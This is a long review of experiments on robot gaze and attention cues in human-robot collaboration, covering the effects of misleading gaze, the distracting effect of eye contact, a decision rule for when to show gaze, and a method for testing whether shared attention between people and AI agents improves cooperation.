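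The extra time didn't reliably improve the memory task in either experiment. People who predicted faster tended to do better on it, but they may just be good at both. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch think the memory task may have been too insensitive to reveal a benefit, which is possible, but half a second may also be too little to help much with counting shapes. It's also unclear whether the cues made the job feel easier, because participants who saw the eyes reported the highest workload in the original experiment and the lowest in the repeat.

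The 2025 experiment shows an effect on attention but no clear effect on prediction. Prediction did change in the 2026 experiments, without a clear effect on the work that followed. A designer who wants a factory to run faster has to measure the work itself, because a gain in attention or prediction may not speed it up.

### After two false cues

On the seventh and eighth trials of the second block, the eyes or arrows pointed to one square while the arm moved to another. In the 2025 experiment, only 9 of the 28 people who saw cues noticed the mismatch, and their predictions didn't get reliably slower. This fits with how little they had relied on the cues. In 2026, when people knew what the cues meant, 25 of 28 noticed in the original experiment and 22 of 28 in the repeat.

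In both 2026 experiments, people who saw eyes or arrows then took longer to predict the target over the next six trials, even though the cues were correct again. People who saw no cues didn't slow down. The advantage of the eyes over a blank screen was no longer statistically reliable during those trials. People also spent more time looking at the arm, which suggests they were waiting to see where it went.

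They had some reason to be careful, but how much depends on the consequences of a mistake. By that point the cue had been right on 18 of 20 trials, or 90% of the time. If it remains that reliable and acting on a correct cue saves 0.65 seconds, acting on the cue is worthwhile unless a mistake loses more than nine times as much, or about 5.9 seconds. Tapping the wrong square on a tablet probably loses less time than that, so people were more cautious than the cue's record justified. But two errors in a row might mean that something had broken, and if the robot were carrying a pan of hot oil, anyone standing nearby would be sensible to wait for the arm.

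Trust followed a similar course. In the original experiment, average trust in the robot with eyes fell from 3.75 to 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the block with false cues, then rose to 3.39 after another block without errors. With arrows, it fell from 4.14 to 3.18, then rose to 3.93. The repeat experiment gave much the same results. Trust hardly changed among people without cues, who had seen no errors.

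Performance recovered too, at least in part. Predictions became faster over the third block, and people who saw the eyes were again the fastest group on average, but the differences between the three groups fell just short of significance in both experiments. With 14 people in each group, it is hard to distinguish a smaller benefit from none. When Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch pooled the two experiments, they found that the eyes still had a reliable advantage over a blank screen after the false cues, but the arrows did not. The eyes' advantage was about two thirds of its earlier size.

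### Eyes compared with arrows

If a robot's eyes help people because people see the robot as attending to something, arrows should help less, since nobody thinks an arrow can see. If the eyes help only by showing where the arm is going, arrows that are equally easy to read should help just as much.

Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, asked 39 people to identify a small letter that appeared in one of eight places on a computer screen. Just before it appeared, a pair of human eyes, drawn robot eyes or arrows turned towards one of the places, and the letter appeared there about four times in five. People answered faster when the cue was right, by 0.12 to 0.18 seconds depending on the kind of cue, but the differences between kinds weren't reliable.

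People who saw the drawn eyes gave the fastest answers overall. Onnasch and colleagues interpret this as evidence that such eyes trigger an automatic, social response and are easier to see than real ones. But these people were also relatively fast when the eyes pointed to the wrong place, and the researchers note that an automatic pull towards that place should have slowed them down. With only 9 to 11 people per group, one group may have contained quicker people by chance. The cues were also right often enough to be worth following on purpose, so the results don't show that anyone followed them automatically.

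In the 2026 experiments with the robot arm, the arrows provided roughly half the benefit of the eyes. In the original experiment, the arrows saved 0.28 seconds and the eyes saved 0.65; in the repeat, the arrows saved 0.35 and the eyes 0.57. Neither experiment alone showed reliably faster predictions with eyes than with arrows. When Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch pooled the trials from before the false cues, predictions were faster with eyes than with arrows (p = 0.044) and faster with arrows than with a blank screen (p = 0.025). These were two of six exploratory comparisons of prediction times, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for six comparisons. The evidence that the eyes moved people's attention sooner than the arrows did is somewhat stronger (p = 0.006).

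If the averages are about right, much of the benefit comes from information rather than anything social, since arrows can provide it too. The rest might be social, but it could also arise because people used the eyes more. In the original 2026 experiment, ten of the 14 people with the eyes said they used them often or always, compared with five of the 14 with the arrows. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch also suggest that people read depth better from eyes than from arrows, which they are used to seeing as signs for left and right. The eyes could therefore show locations more clearly without having any social effect. People with the eyes didn't rate the robot as significantly more human-like than the others did, and in both experiments its appearance scored below 20 out of 100 in every group.

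In a second experiment, Staudte and Crocker tried to answer a similar question without arrows by asking 36 new people to correct the robot's false sentences. Suppose the robot says that the cylinder is taller than the brown pyramid, when it is actually shorter. A listener could correct this by saying that the cylinder is shorter than the brown pyramid, or that it is taller than the pink one. Most corrections kept the brown pyramid, since the robot had named it. But the odds of switching to the pink pyramid were nearly ten times as high when the robot had looked at it as when the robot had looked at the brown one.

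Staudte and Crocker conclude that people treat a robot's gaze as evidence of what the robot intends to talk about, and that the gaze does more than draw their eyes to an object. This seems right, but an arrow pointing at the pink pyramid might have had the same effect if listeners assumed that the robot controlled it. People can use a signal to work out what a machine is about to do, or was trying to say, without believing that the machine sees anything.

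Joint attention in the full sense may not have contributed to any of the gains in speed. Sawyer's eyes didn't respond to where participants were looking, and the robot in the videos couldn't detect whether anyone was watching. Staudte and Crocker acknowledge the limits of video and use "joint attention" for something closer to gaze following. The iCub looked at its partner before searching for the cube, but its program didn't check whether the partner had followed its gaze. In all these tasks, the robot already had the answer and the person only had to read it. As with Simon, a lamp might have worked just as well. Comparing a lamp with the robot's eyes would show whether people benefit more from a robot that seems to look.

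## When a robot's gaze misleads or slows people

In most of the experiments described so far, the robot usually looked at the right object. A kitchen robot will sometimes look at the wrong one. If it mistakes the salt for the sugar and looks at the wrong jar, Ruth could be worse off than if it had kept its head still. The harm seems to depend on whether she has another way to find the right jar and how much she relies on the robot.

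### Sorting cubes beside an unreliable robot

Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, had 49 people sort cubes opposite an iCub. A large screen lay flat between the person and the robot, with one container on the left and one on the right. On each trial, the person took a blue or yellow cube, and a two-coloured bar appeared beside each container. The cube belonged in the container whose bar had more of the cube's colour. The bars differed by 5 or 8 percentage points on easy trials and by 1 or 4 on hard trials, so a hard choice might be between bars that were 70% and 71% blue.

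Before the person could move the cube, iCub looked down, looked at the person and then turned its head and eyes to one container. Its gaze was valid if it turned to the correct container and invalid otherwise. The gaze was valid on 80% of trials for 24 people and on 50% for the other 25, for whom it was no help in predicting the correct container. After each of the 120 trials, the screen showed whether the person had chosen correctly, so people could learn how far to trust the robot.

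| Robot's gaze | Trials | Errors with valid gaze | Errors with invalid gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Hard | 16% | 31% |
| Right 50% of the time | Hard | 20% | 22% |
| Right 80% of the time | Easy | 3% | 4% |
| Right 50% of the time | Easy | 4% | 5% |

The robot's gaze made a reliable difference only in the first row, where people made about 15 percentage points more errors when the gaze was invalid than when it was valid. They apparently followed the robot when they couldn't tell the bars apart and it had usually been right before. When it was wrong on a hard trial, they made more errors than people whose robot had been useless all along (31% against 22%). When it was right, they made somewhat fewer errors than those people (16% against 20%), but that difference wasn't statistically reliable.

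### Whether the gaze was worth having

Those percentages don't show whether the more reliable robot helped overall, because its invalid looks were rare. If its gaze was valid equally often on hard and easy trials, the net error rates on hard trials were:

- with the robot that was right 80% of the time, 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 31 = 19%
- with the robot that was right 50% of the time, 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 22 = 21%

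The gain is only 2 points. Judging by how much people varied within each group, its standard error is about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Perez-Osorio and colleagues also found no main effect of reliability, meaning the two groups' error rates didn't differ significantly when averaged over all conditions. This comparison doesn't quite test the net benefit, because it gives valid and invalid trials equal weight even though the more reliable robot looked the right way four times as often as the wrong way. It also includes the easy trials, where nobody needed help.

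Someone who ignored the bars and copied the more reliable robot would have been wrong 20% of the time, so people who used both the bars and the robot did about as well as they would have by copying it. This is not very surprising, because if a person would be right 79% of the time alone and the robot is right 80% of the time, the two are almost equally likely to be right when they disagree.

People can do much better only if they know when they are guessing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that without help they would err on 35% of trials when the bars differ by 1 point and 7% when they differ by 4, for an average of 21%. If they copied the robot only on the 1-point trials, they would err on 20% of those and still 7% of the others, for an average of 13.5%. If the real figures were at all similar, people missed most of the possible benefit.

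The robot's gaze would have to be right about two thirds of the time to break even. This assumes that the first group's error rates stayed at 16% when the gaze was right and 31% when it was wrong, whatever the robot's accuracy, r. The group's net error rate would then match the other group's 21% when 16r + 31(1 − r) = 21, which gives r = 2/3.

The assumption of fixed error rates is doubtful because people adjust to a robot's accuracy. It implies an error rate of 23.5% for people working with a robot that is 50% accurate, but people who had such a robot made errors only 21% of the time, and its gaze hardly affected them. As a robot becomes less accurate, people should follow its gaze less, so its mistakes should cause fewer errors. The two-thirds figure makes more sense for a robot that has just become less accurate, perhaps because grease has coated its camera, and whose partner hasn't noticed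 yet.

The 21% is also an imperfect baseline because it comes from people who had a robot in front of them looking left and right at random, which may have distracted them. Perez-Osorio and colleagues didn't include a condition without gaze, so either group might have done better if the robot had kept its head still.

### Looking at the wrong bottle

The people sorting cubes could not easily tell when the robot's gaze was wrong. The second experiment by Perez-Osorio and colleagues tested gaze that conflicted with something people already knew. In it, 39 people stood facing iCub across a table holding two transparent bottles. A recorded voice mentioned "something to drink", "something to do the laundry" or the nice weather. A projector under the table then coloured one bottle yellow, for orange juice, and the other blue, for fabric softener, and iCub looked at one of them.

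Next, a letter appeared under one of the bottles for 0.3 seconds, and people pressed a key to show whether it was a V or a T. The letter was equally likely to be under either bottle, wherever iCub had looked. Finally, the robot handed over a bottle, and half the time it was the appropriate one. The table gives average response times to the letter in milliseconds.

| Bottle iCub looked at | Letter under that bottle | Letter under the other bottle |
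|---|---|---|
| The one that suited the request | 424 | 466 |
| The one that didn't | 463 | 448 |
| Either one, after the remark about the weather | 450 | 473 |

When iCub looked at the juice after a request for a drink, people responded about 0.04 seconds faster to a letter under the juice than to one under the softener. When it looked at the softener instead, they were no faster to respond to a letter under the softener. They spent 92% of their looking time on the robot's face, so these differences mostly reflect shifts of attention without eye movements.

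The request can't explain all the results, although it alone might have drawn people's attention to the juice. The robot's gaze also had an effect after the remark about the weather, when neither bottle was more relevant. And people spotted a letter under the requested bottle faster if iCub had looked there too. Perez-Osorio and colleagues can't tell whether a look at the wrong bottle failed to attract attention or attracted it while the request drew attention to the other bottle.

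These are differences of hundredths of a second in spotting a letter, so they don't show which bottle people would have picked up. Still, the two experiments suggest that a wrong look does most damage when nothing else reveals that it is wrong. If Ruth asks for sugar and the robot looks at the bleach, she will probably ignore its gaze, but if it looks at salt in a jar just like the sugar jar, she may well put salt in the cake.

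### An experiment in which wrong gaze did no measurable harm

In *Speech and Gaze Conflicts in Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions* (Admoni, Datsikas and Scassellati, 2014), people could always find the answer without the robot's gaze. The robot, a yellow toy called MyKeepon that is shaped like a small snowman, sat behind nine white blocks, with a cube, a pyramid and a cylinder in each of three coloured zones. A computer voice gave instructions such as "Please pick the cube in the green zone", and 22 people pressed the button in front of the block as quickly as they could.

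On a third of the trials, the robot looked at the correct block before the voice named the colour. On another third, it looked at a block of the same shape in a different zone, and on the rest it didn't move.

| Robot's gaze | Average response time |
|---|---|
| At the correct block | 4.572 seconds |
| At a wrong block | 4.814 seconds |
| No movement | 4.834 seconds |

People responded about a quarter of a second faster when the robot looked at the correct block than when it didn't move, and looking at the wrong block didn't measurably slow them. Half of the robot's looks were at the wrong block, yet people were still 0.14 seconds faster on average when it looked at a block than when it kept still. They pressed the wrong button on only five of almost 1,800 trials. A smaller experiment, with nine people and a human actor in place of the robot, produced the same pattern.

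There are two reasons to suspect that wrong gaze did some harm that these averages hide. One, which Admoni and colleagues point out, is that the robot looked up at the person before looking at any block, right or wrong, but not on trials without gaze. Looking up may have alerted people that an instruction was coming, which would have made up for some of the time they lost by following a wrong look.

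The other reason is practice. Everyone did nine trials without gaze, then nine with correct gaze and nine with wrong gaze, and finally 54 in random order. A third of the trials without gaze therefore came at the very start, when people were probably slowest. This would make wrong gaze look less harmful by comparison.

The condition without gaze is still valuable. In *Misleading Robot Signals in a Classification Task Induce Cognitive Load* (Abubshait, Parenti and colleagues, 2022), people sorted objects by colour after an iCub on a screen looked at the correct bin or the wrong one. They responded more slowly after a wrong look, and their brain activity showed more of the slow waves that researchers associate with mental conflict. But the robot always looked at one of the bins when people had to sort an object, so the gap in response times could mean that wrong looks slowed people, that correct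 looks sped them up, or both.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between sorting cubes and pressing buttons is probably what people could rely on besides gaze. MyKeepon's partners could start planning a movement when it looked at a block, then change their minds when they heard the colour. People comparing two nearly identical bars learned that they had chosen wrongly only after dropping the cube.

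The researchers also measured different things. In the button task, the spoken instructions left no doubt about the answer, so wrong gaze could hardly cause errors and any harm had to appear as lost time. In the cube task, people had to wait for the robot to look before they could move, so any harm was more likely to appear as errors.

The robots' overall accuracy explains less. MyKeepon was right on half of the trials in which it looked at a block, and the less reliable iCub was also right half the time, but MyKeepon's gaze was more useful. A person choosing between the iCub's two containers could do as well by guessing. In MyKeepon's task, three blocks were still possible after the voice had said "cube", so a guess would be right only a third of the time and following MyKeepon's gaze improved the odds.

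Admoni and colleagues suggest that task difficulty matters too. They contrast their results with those of Staudte and Crocker, whose sentence-judging task would have left people less spare capacity to recover from wrong gaze. But people in that task weren't reliably slower with wrong gaze than with neutral gaze either, so the contrast may be smaller than Admoni and colleagues suggest.

Pointing could be a useful intermediate case, since it gives people some information about the target but may not fully identify it. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) had 28 people predict which spot on a touchscreen a robot called NICO was reaching for. The arm stopped after 60% or 80% of its path. NICO looked at the target in some trials and slightly to one side of it in others. The researchers report no results for the trials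 where NICO looked to the side, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether a misleading gaze affects people's predictions when they can also see the arm.

In their other results, people were more accurate with gaze and pointing together than with either alone. Gaze alone was a better cue than an arm that stopped at 60%, but worse than one that stopped at 80%. This suggests that, if people rely more on the better cue, a conflicting gaze would mislead them more when the arm stops early.

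### Eyes as a distraction

A robot can also slow people down by making eye contact. *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity* (Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 40 people played Chicken against the robot iCub. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or keep going. People looked at the robot before each choice, and it either made eye contact or looked away. They took longer to choose when it made eye contact, even though its gaze was unrelated to its next move.

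Kompatsiari, Belkaid and colleagues (2022) analysed the delay in a conference summary of the work, *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making*, using a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for a decision. Eye contact raised the threshold, so people seemed to need more evidence before deciding. The Italian Institute of Technology's *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* suggests that people may have been thinking harder about the robot's choices or trying to ignore its gaze. It warns that social signals from robots could be distracting in factories or air traffic control.

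A slower, more cautious decision can be useful when a mistake would be serious. Eye contact also has other benefits. *Robot’s Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* describes earlier experiments in which people found iCub more engaging when it made eye contact and were less likely to deceive it afterwards. But if Ruth is trying to decide whether the caramel is about to burn, a robot that looks into her eyes may delay her when she needs to act quickly.

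Eyes may also slow physical work. Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *The robot eyes don't have it*, had 38 people take tools from a two-armed Baxter robot in virtual reality. Each person did 40 handovers, half with eyes on the robot's screen and half with the screen off. Handovers took longer with the eyes, especially when the robot was further away. People also rated the robot with eyes as more trustworthy, but by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

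The evidence for slower handovers is fairly weak (p = 0.045). The robot planned its movements afresh and their duration varied, which would have added noise to the measured times. Pilacinski and colleagues also take wider pupils as a sign that people were more comfortable when the robot had no eyes. But pupils also widen with mental effort and alarm, and in this experiment they were wider when the robot was close enough to hit the person.

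Baxter's eyes followed its moving hand, so people could learn little from the eyes that they couldn't learn from the hand. In the Berlin experiments, the eyes moved before the arm did, which helped people who knew what this meant. The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that a robot's eyes should give people information early enough to use. Otherwise the eyes are one more thing to look at, and some of Baxter's partners said that feeling watched was unpleasant.

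Working with a robot doesn't necessarily reduce a person's mental load. *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* (Cavicchi, Abubshait and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people shared a simple task with a robot hand on a screen. They performed no better than they would have alone, apparently because they still kept the whole task in mind.

### When to show gaze and when to withhold it

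Suppose a correct look gains b compared with no look, a wrong look loses h, and the robot estimates its chance of being right as c. It should look if c × b is greater than (1 − c) × h. In the cube task, a correct look prevented 5 errors per 100 hard trials and a wrong one caused 10, if we use the group with the useless robot as the baseline for no gaze. The robot should then look only if c is above two thirds. In the button task, a correct look saved a quarter of a second and a wrong one did almost no harm, so the robot might as well look even when it isn't sure.

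The threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do. If a wrong look could lead Ruth to grab a hot handle, and that harm would be 19 times as large as the benefit of a correct look, the robot should look only when it is more than 95% sure. The rule also requires accurate confidence estimates. If the robot is right only 70% of the time when it calculates 95%, it will mislead her far more often than its designer intended.

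Perez-Osorio and colleagues recommend that robots match their gaze to what they are about to do, keep it reliable or show how confident they are, and give stronger guidance when a task is hard. The last recommendation needs some care because their iCub followed a script, so it could be as accurate on hard trials as on easy ones. A robot that had to judge the bars through a camera would probably make most of its mistakes on the hard trials, when people are most likely to follow it.

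Strong guidance makes sense when a task is hard for the person but easy for the robot. If the salt and the sugar are in identical jars, they may look the same to both Ruth and the robot's camera. But if the robot recorded which jar Omar filled with sugar, it has information that she lacks and should clearly direct its gaze at that jar. If it is only guessing from the camera image, it would do better to tell her that it isn't sure.

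Withholding gaze is difficult because a robot's head always points somewhere, and people may take random movements for signals, as some viewers of the robot Mini did. A robot with nothing to point out should have a resting position that people can recognise, such as looking down at its hands. If it has to search the room, it could use a wide-angle camera and keep its head still, so that Ruth doesn't mistake its search for a suggestion.

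By default, the robot probably shouldn't make eye contact while someone is deciding. It can do so beforehand, to get Ruth's attention, and again afterwards, to show that it has seen what she did. It should also avoid slow head turns that won't help her, because people may wait for them to finish, as Mwangi and colleagues found in their memory game.

### Correcting a wrong look

None of these robots noticed and corrected its own misleading gaze, so any advice on how to do this is inferred from the results. The button task suggests that speech can correct a misleading gaze if it comes in time. MyKeepon's partners almost always followed the voice when it conflicted with the robot's gaze.

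If the kitchen robot detects that it has looked at the salt instead of the sugar, it should speak before Ruth picks up the jar. Turning to the other jar might not be enough, since she may already have looked away from the robot. It could say, "Not that one, the sugar is on the left", and look at the sugar as it speaks. If its arm is already moving towards the salt, it should stop the arm first, or Ruth will have to work out whether to follow its words or its movement. If it can no longer determine which jar is right, it should say so and return to its resting position.

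The robot can also make its mistakes easier to catch by stating the goal before it looks. If it says "I'm getting the sugar" and then turns to the bleach, Ruth can see something is wrong. This won't help if the two jars are identical. The robot would then need to give a detail she can check, such as the label underneath.

A correction may not restore Ruth's confidence at once. In the later Berlin experiments, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch found that two false cues slowed people for several trials afterwards. After a mistake, the robot should therefore give Ruth more time to respond before it treats its signal as missed and points again.

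## How to test whether shared attention improves cooperation

Researchers have tested robot gaze on people, mostly with robots that followed a script. They have tested agents that exchange attention maps only with other agents. Neither kind of experiment shows whether a person and a machine cooperate better because each responds to the other's attention. A test of that would have six steps:

1. State the coordination problem, including what each partner can't find out without the other.
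2. Choose an outcome that measures the work as well as people's opinions of it.
3. Choose controls that remove rival explanations.
4. Choose partners the agent hasn't trained with.
5. Fix the number of participants before starting.
6. Check that the partners use the signal.

### The problem and the outcome

"Better cooperation" is too vague to test. A designer should be able to say how well a pair could do without sharing attention, and therefore how much they could improve. For example, two strangers choosing among five identical cards match 20% of the time, so shared attention could raise that rate by up to 80 percentage points.

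When an agent can do most of a task alone, the team's score may not show changes in how people and the agent divide the work. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running experiments with people and agents, describes a cooking game of this kind. The team's score stayed about the same over the experiment, even as people tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent. Recording who did what would reveal such a change.

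In the 2024 experiment by García-Martínez and colleagues, 91 people played "Odds and Evens" against the robot Mini. Both players show some fingers, and the winner depends on whether the total is odd or even. During the game, hidden speakers played sounds such as breaking glass, and a screen to one side showed animations. With 46 of the players, Mini followed their attention and remarked on the distraction ("It looks like something has caught your attention"). With the other 45, it moved at random. Afterwards, people rated Mini on five-point scales, but the experiment did not measure performance.

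| Rating | Mini responded | Mini didn't respond | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.50 | 3.13 | Yes (p = 0.012) |
| Competence | 4.25 | 4.06 | No |
| Discomfort | 1.20 | 1.34 | No |

The abstract also reports an improvement in competence, but only the men's ratings support this (4.31 against 3.91). Women rated the responsive robot slightly lower (4.16 against 4.22). The higher warmth might also come from Mini's remarks rather than from where it looked, since only the responsive robot made those remarks.

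These results could not show better cooperation, because the players were opponents in a game of chance. People may well prefer a robot that notices what they notice, but that doesn't mean they would finish a shared task, such as making dinner, any sooner with it.

In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) measured performance, though they studied shared beliefs about goals rather than gaze. Each participant steered a worker to one of four stations. An AI "fetcher" had to guess the station from the worker's movements and bring the right tool. One group could always see which stations the fetcher still thought possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and a third never saw it. The score was the number of steps until the fetcher joined the worker at the station. The researchers recruited 313 people and kept 279, who each played four scenarios three times.

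The groups didn't differ reliably in steps (p = 0.965), time (p = 0.928), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or workload (p = 0.235). The evidence that sharing beliefs helped people's sense of collaboration comes from their written answers, which ChatGPT-4o sorted into themes and a researcher checked. In those answers, 36% of the people who never saw the fetcher's beliefs described being confused by it, and 49% of those who always saw them described trying to influence it. These percentages measure different things, so the benefit to perceived collaboration is much less certain than the lack of a large benefit to performance.

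The display may have shown people little they didn't already know. The fetcher lowered a station's probability whenever the worker moved away from it, so anyone who understood this could work out the list from their own moves. A display might help more if it showed something people couldn't infer.

Ratings and scores can also diverge when performance does improve. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people each played with three agents. Teams scored higher with the new agent than with either alternative, but people rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than only one of the two. The researchers had slowed the agents to the speed of an average player so that none could score higher just by pressing buttons faster.

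### What each control removes

A higher score with shared attention has several possible explanations besides the sharing. Each control below removes one of them.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The same architecture without the attention reward | The agents have a better network |
| A plain message channel | Any extra information would help as much |
| Arrows in place of eyes | People only need to know the location, however the robot shows it |
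| A shuffled or delayed attention signal | Any moving signal alerts people or helps training, whatever it contains |
| Cross-play in place of self-play | The partners rely on a convention from training |

Controlling for architecture matters because a new method often comes with a new network. In Lee and colleagues' coin-collecting game, the network accounted for all of the improvement, and the reward for matching attention added nothing.

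A message channel is a fair comparison only if it carries about as much information as the attention signal, at the same times and after the same training. An attention map over five cards can convey more than a message naming one card, because the map can show how the agent ranks all five. The designer could make the two comparable by sending only the card with the most weight instead of the full map. Benintendi and colleagues showed that their agents needed each other's maps, but didn't compare the maps with ordinary messages.

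When a test compares a robot's eyes with arrows, the arrows should show location as clearly as the eyes do. A pair of eyes may give more spatial information than a single arrow, so Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler (2022), in *Humans Can't Resist Robot Eyes*, showed people arrows, drawn robot eyes and photographed human eyes singly and in pairs. The test should also include some wrong cues. *Attentional cueing* reports that gaze is harder to override than arrows, so a robot with eyes might do more harm than one with arrows when it is mistaken.

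To shuffle the signal, the program replays attention from a different round. The signal still moves naturally but is unrelated to the current task. A partner who has learned to trust the signal will follow it to the wrong place, so comparing only live and shuffled signals can overstate the benefit of sharing attention. The experiment therefore also needs a condition with no signal. Suppose pairs succeed 80% of the time with the live signal, 50% with none and 40% with a shuffled one. Sharing attention raised their success rate by 30 percentage points, but the comparison with the shuffled signal would put the gain at 40.

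A signal delayed by two seconds is still accurate. If the delay removes the benefit, the partners probably need to respond to each other from moment to moment. If the benefit remains, they may only need to learn about a target that doesn't move.

### Strangers, stand-ins and people

Cross-play is the easiest way to test agents with unfamiliar partners, but a robot will also have to work in unfamiliar kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with new partners and new layouts at once. The agents had to stop together at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play in many layouts coped with new goal positions, but when they also had new partners, their scores fell to about half those of agents trained with many partners in many layouts. Zhang and colleagues then tested their agents in Overcooked,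 first with programs that imitate people and then with 73 people, who each played with six kinds of agent in random order.

Partners also disappear from view, as Ruth does when she goes to the larder. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, test agents that must estimate where a hidden partner is and what it tends to do. Their tests include people. Such an agent would be a demanding comparison for one that relies on seeing what its partner is attending to.

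Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built human-like stand-ins for the card game Hanabi, in three stages:

1. They trained networks to imitate people, using 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online community.
2. The imitators broke down in situations they hadn't seen. The two-player versions scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, even when playing with themselves. The researchers improved them with reinforcement learning, but penalised them for moving away from the human style. They then scored zero in at most 0.1% of games.
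3. The researchers compared the results with human play. The two-player stand-ins correctly predicted 63% of people's moves in games they hadn't trained on, slightly fewer than the imitators did. When they could give a hint, they did so 45% and 48% of the time, compared with 47% in the human games.

Entrants can train their agents on 3,079 of the human games. They must register their experiment in advance, and then get a single run of 1,000 games with the stand-ins over the internet. They never receive the stand-ins, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the stand-ins' quirks.

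In two-player games, the stand-ins for human players averaged 22.76 out of 25 with each other. The best agent trained without human data averaged 21.04 with them, an other-play agent 13.91 and an ordinary self-play agent 10.16. Other-play also beat self-play when Hu and colleagues tested their agents with people. The agents and players were different, but the matching order is mildly reassuring. Dizdarević and colleagues still consider games with real people the final test of their stand-ins.

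Stand-ins for human partners that learned from records of Hanabi games can't test shared attention, because those records contain moves and hints but not where anyone looked. A suitable stand-in would have to learn from eye-tracking recordings of people who could see where their partner was looking. It should also learn during a session, as people did when the iCub robot wore sunglasses.

### How many people to test

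Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule for estimating how many people a comparison of two groups needs:

n = 16s²/d²

Here n is the number of people per group, s is the standard deviation and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The rule gives about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of s√(2/n), and the true difference must be about 2.8 times this for an 80% chance of significance. Doubling the square of 2.8 gives 15.7, which Lehr rounds to 16.

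If d is in standard deviations, the rule becomes n = 16/d². The Berlin experiments with the robot arm had 14 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 4/√14, or about 1.07 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 16/0.25 = 64 people per group. Mini's competence ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and detecting that would take about 140 people per group, three times as many as took part. Amitai and colleagues had about 93 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

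Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. With 14 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.78 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is 0.5, only about one experiment in four will detect it, and each of those will overestimate it by more than half. Small groups are less of a problem when the effect is very large, as in Huang and Thomaz, where groups of ten differed in teaching errors by about 1.5 standard deviations.

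Testing everyone in both conditions can greatly reduce the number of people needed. If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 32 people in total instead of 128. But people may carry what they learned in the first condition into the second.

In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026), ten people played a word game with the robot NAO, which mostly faced them in one condition and mostly faced the board in the other. In both conditions, they took an average of 1.38 seconds to look at a word the robot had proposed. Ten people are too few to rule out a useful effect. The researchers also conclude that people looked at the robot more when asking it to confirm something (26.7% of the time against 20.8%), but this difference wasn't significant either (p =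 0.10). Lehr's rule uses 8 instead of 16 for a comparison within one group, so detecting a difference of this size would take about 24 people.

### Whether the partners use the signal

A signal can look meaningful without affecting anyone. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents in simple games with a message channel. In one case, an agent's messages predicted its own next action, which the paper calls positive signaling, but they had no effect on its partner, so there was no positive listening. Similar attention maps don't establish positive listening either, since two agents may just be responding to the same picture.

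The best check is to change the signal and keep everything else the same. If the partner is a program, researchers can replay one moment with each possible signal and compare the probabilities of its actions. Lowe and colleagues summarise the result as

I = Σ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

where m is the signal and a is the partner's action. Suppose there are two cards and two equally likely signals. If the agent chooses the card its partner is looking at 90% of the time, I is about 0.37 nats. If it chooses each card half the time whatever the signal, I is 0.

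Researchers should calculate this separately for each situation and then average the results. An agent might go to the card its partner is looking at in half the situations and avoid that card in the other half. If researchers pooled all the situations first, the two responses would cancel out and the agent would seem to ignore the signal.

Because researchers can't replay the same moment with a person, they can have a program change the signal at random on some trials and record what the person does. They should also ask people what they noticed. García-Martínez and colleagues asked players whether anything had distracted them, and later realised they should have asked whether the robot seemed to respond when the players' attention shifted.

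### An experiment with people and agents

The Card Alignment Game is a good starting point, but with a person in the pair it is too easy. If the agent picked a card and kept looking at it, the person could follow and they would match every time, even if the agent could not detect where the person was looking.

To fix this, the program privately tells each partner before each round which two of the five cards are worthless. These four cards are all different, so only one card is good for both partners, and they score only if both choose it. Each partner knows it is one of three cards, so without any signal they succeed 1/3 × 1/3 = 11% of the time. If information goes only from the agent to the person, the agent still has to guess among three cards, so they succeed at most 33% of the time on average. They can do better only if each learns something from the other.

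The person sits at a screen with an eye tracker. The program arranges the cards differently for each partner, so neither can rely on position. They have seven one-second steps before choosing, and each person plays 20 rounds in each of four conditions, in random order:

| Condition | What the agent receives | What the person sees | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live attention | The card the person is looking at | The card with most of the agent's attention | 100% |
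| Recorded gaze | Someone's gaze from another round | The card with most of the agent's attention | 33% |
| Messages | A card the person clicks on | A card the agent chooses to show | 100% |
| No signal | Nothing | Nothing | 11% |

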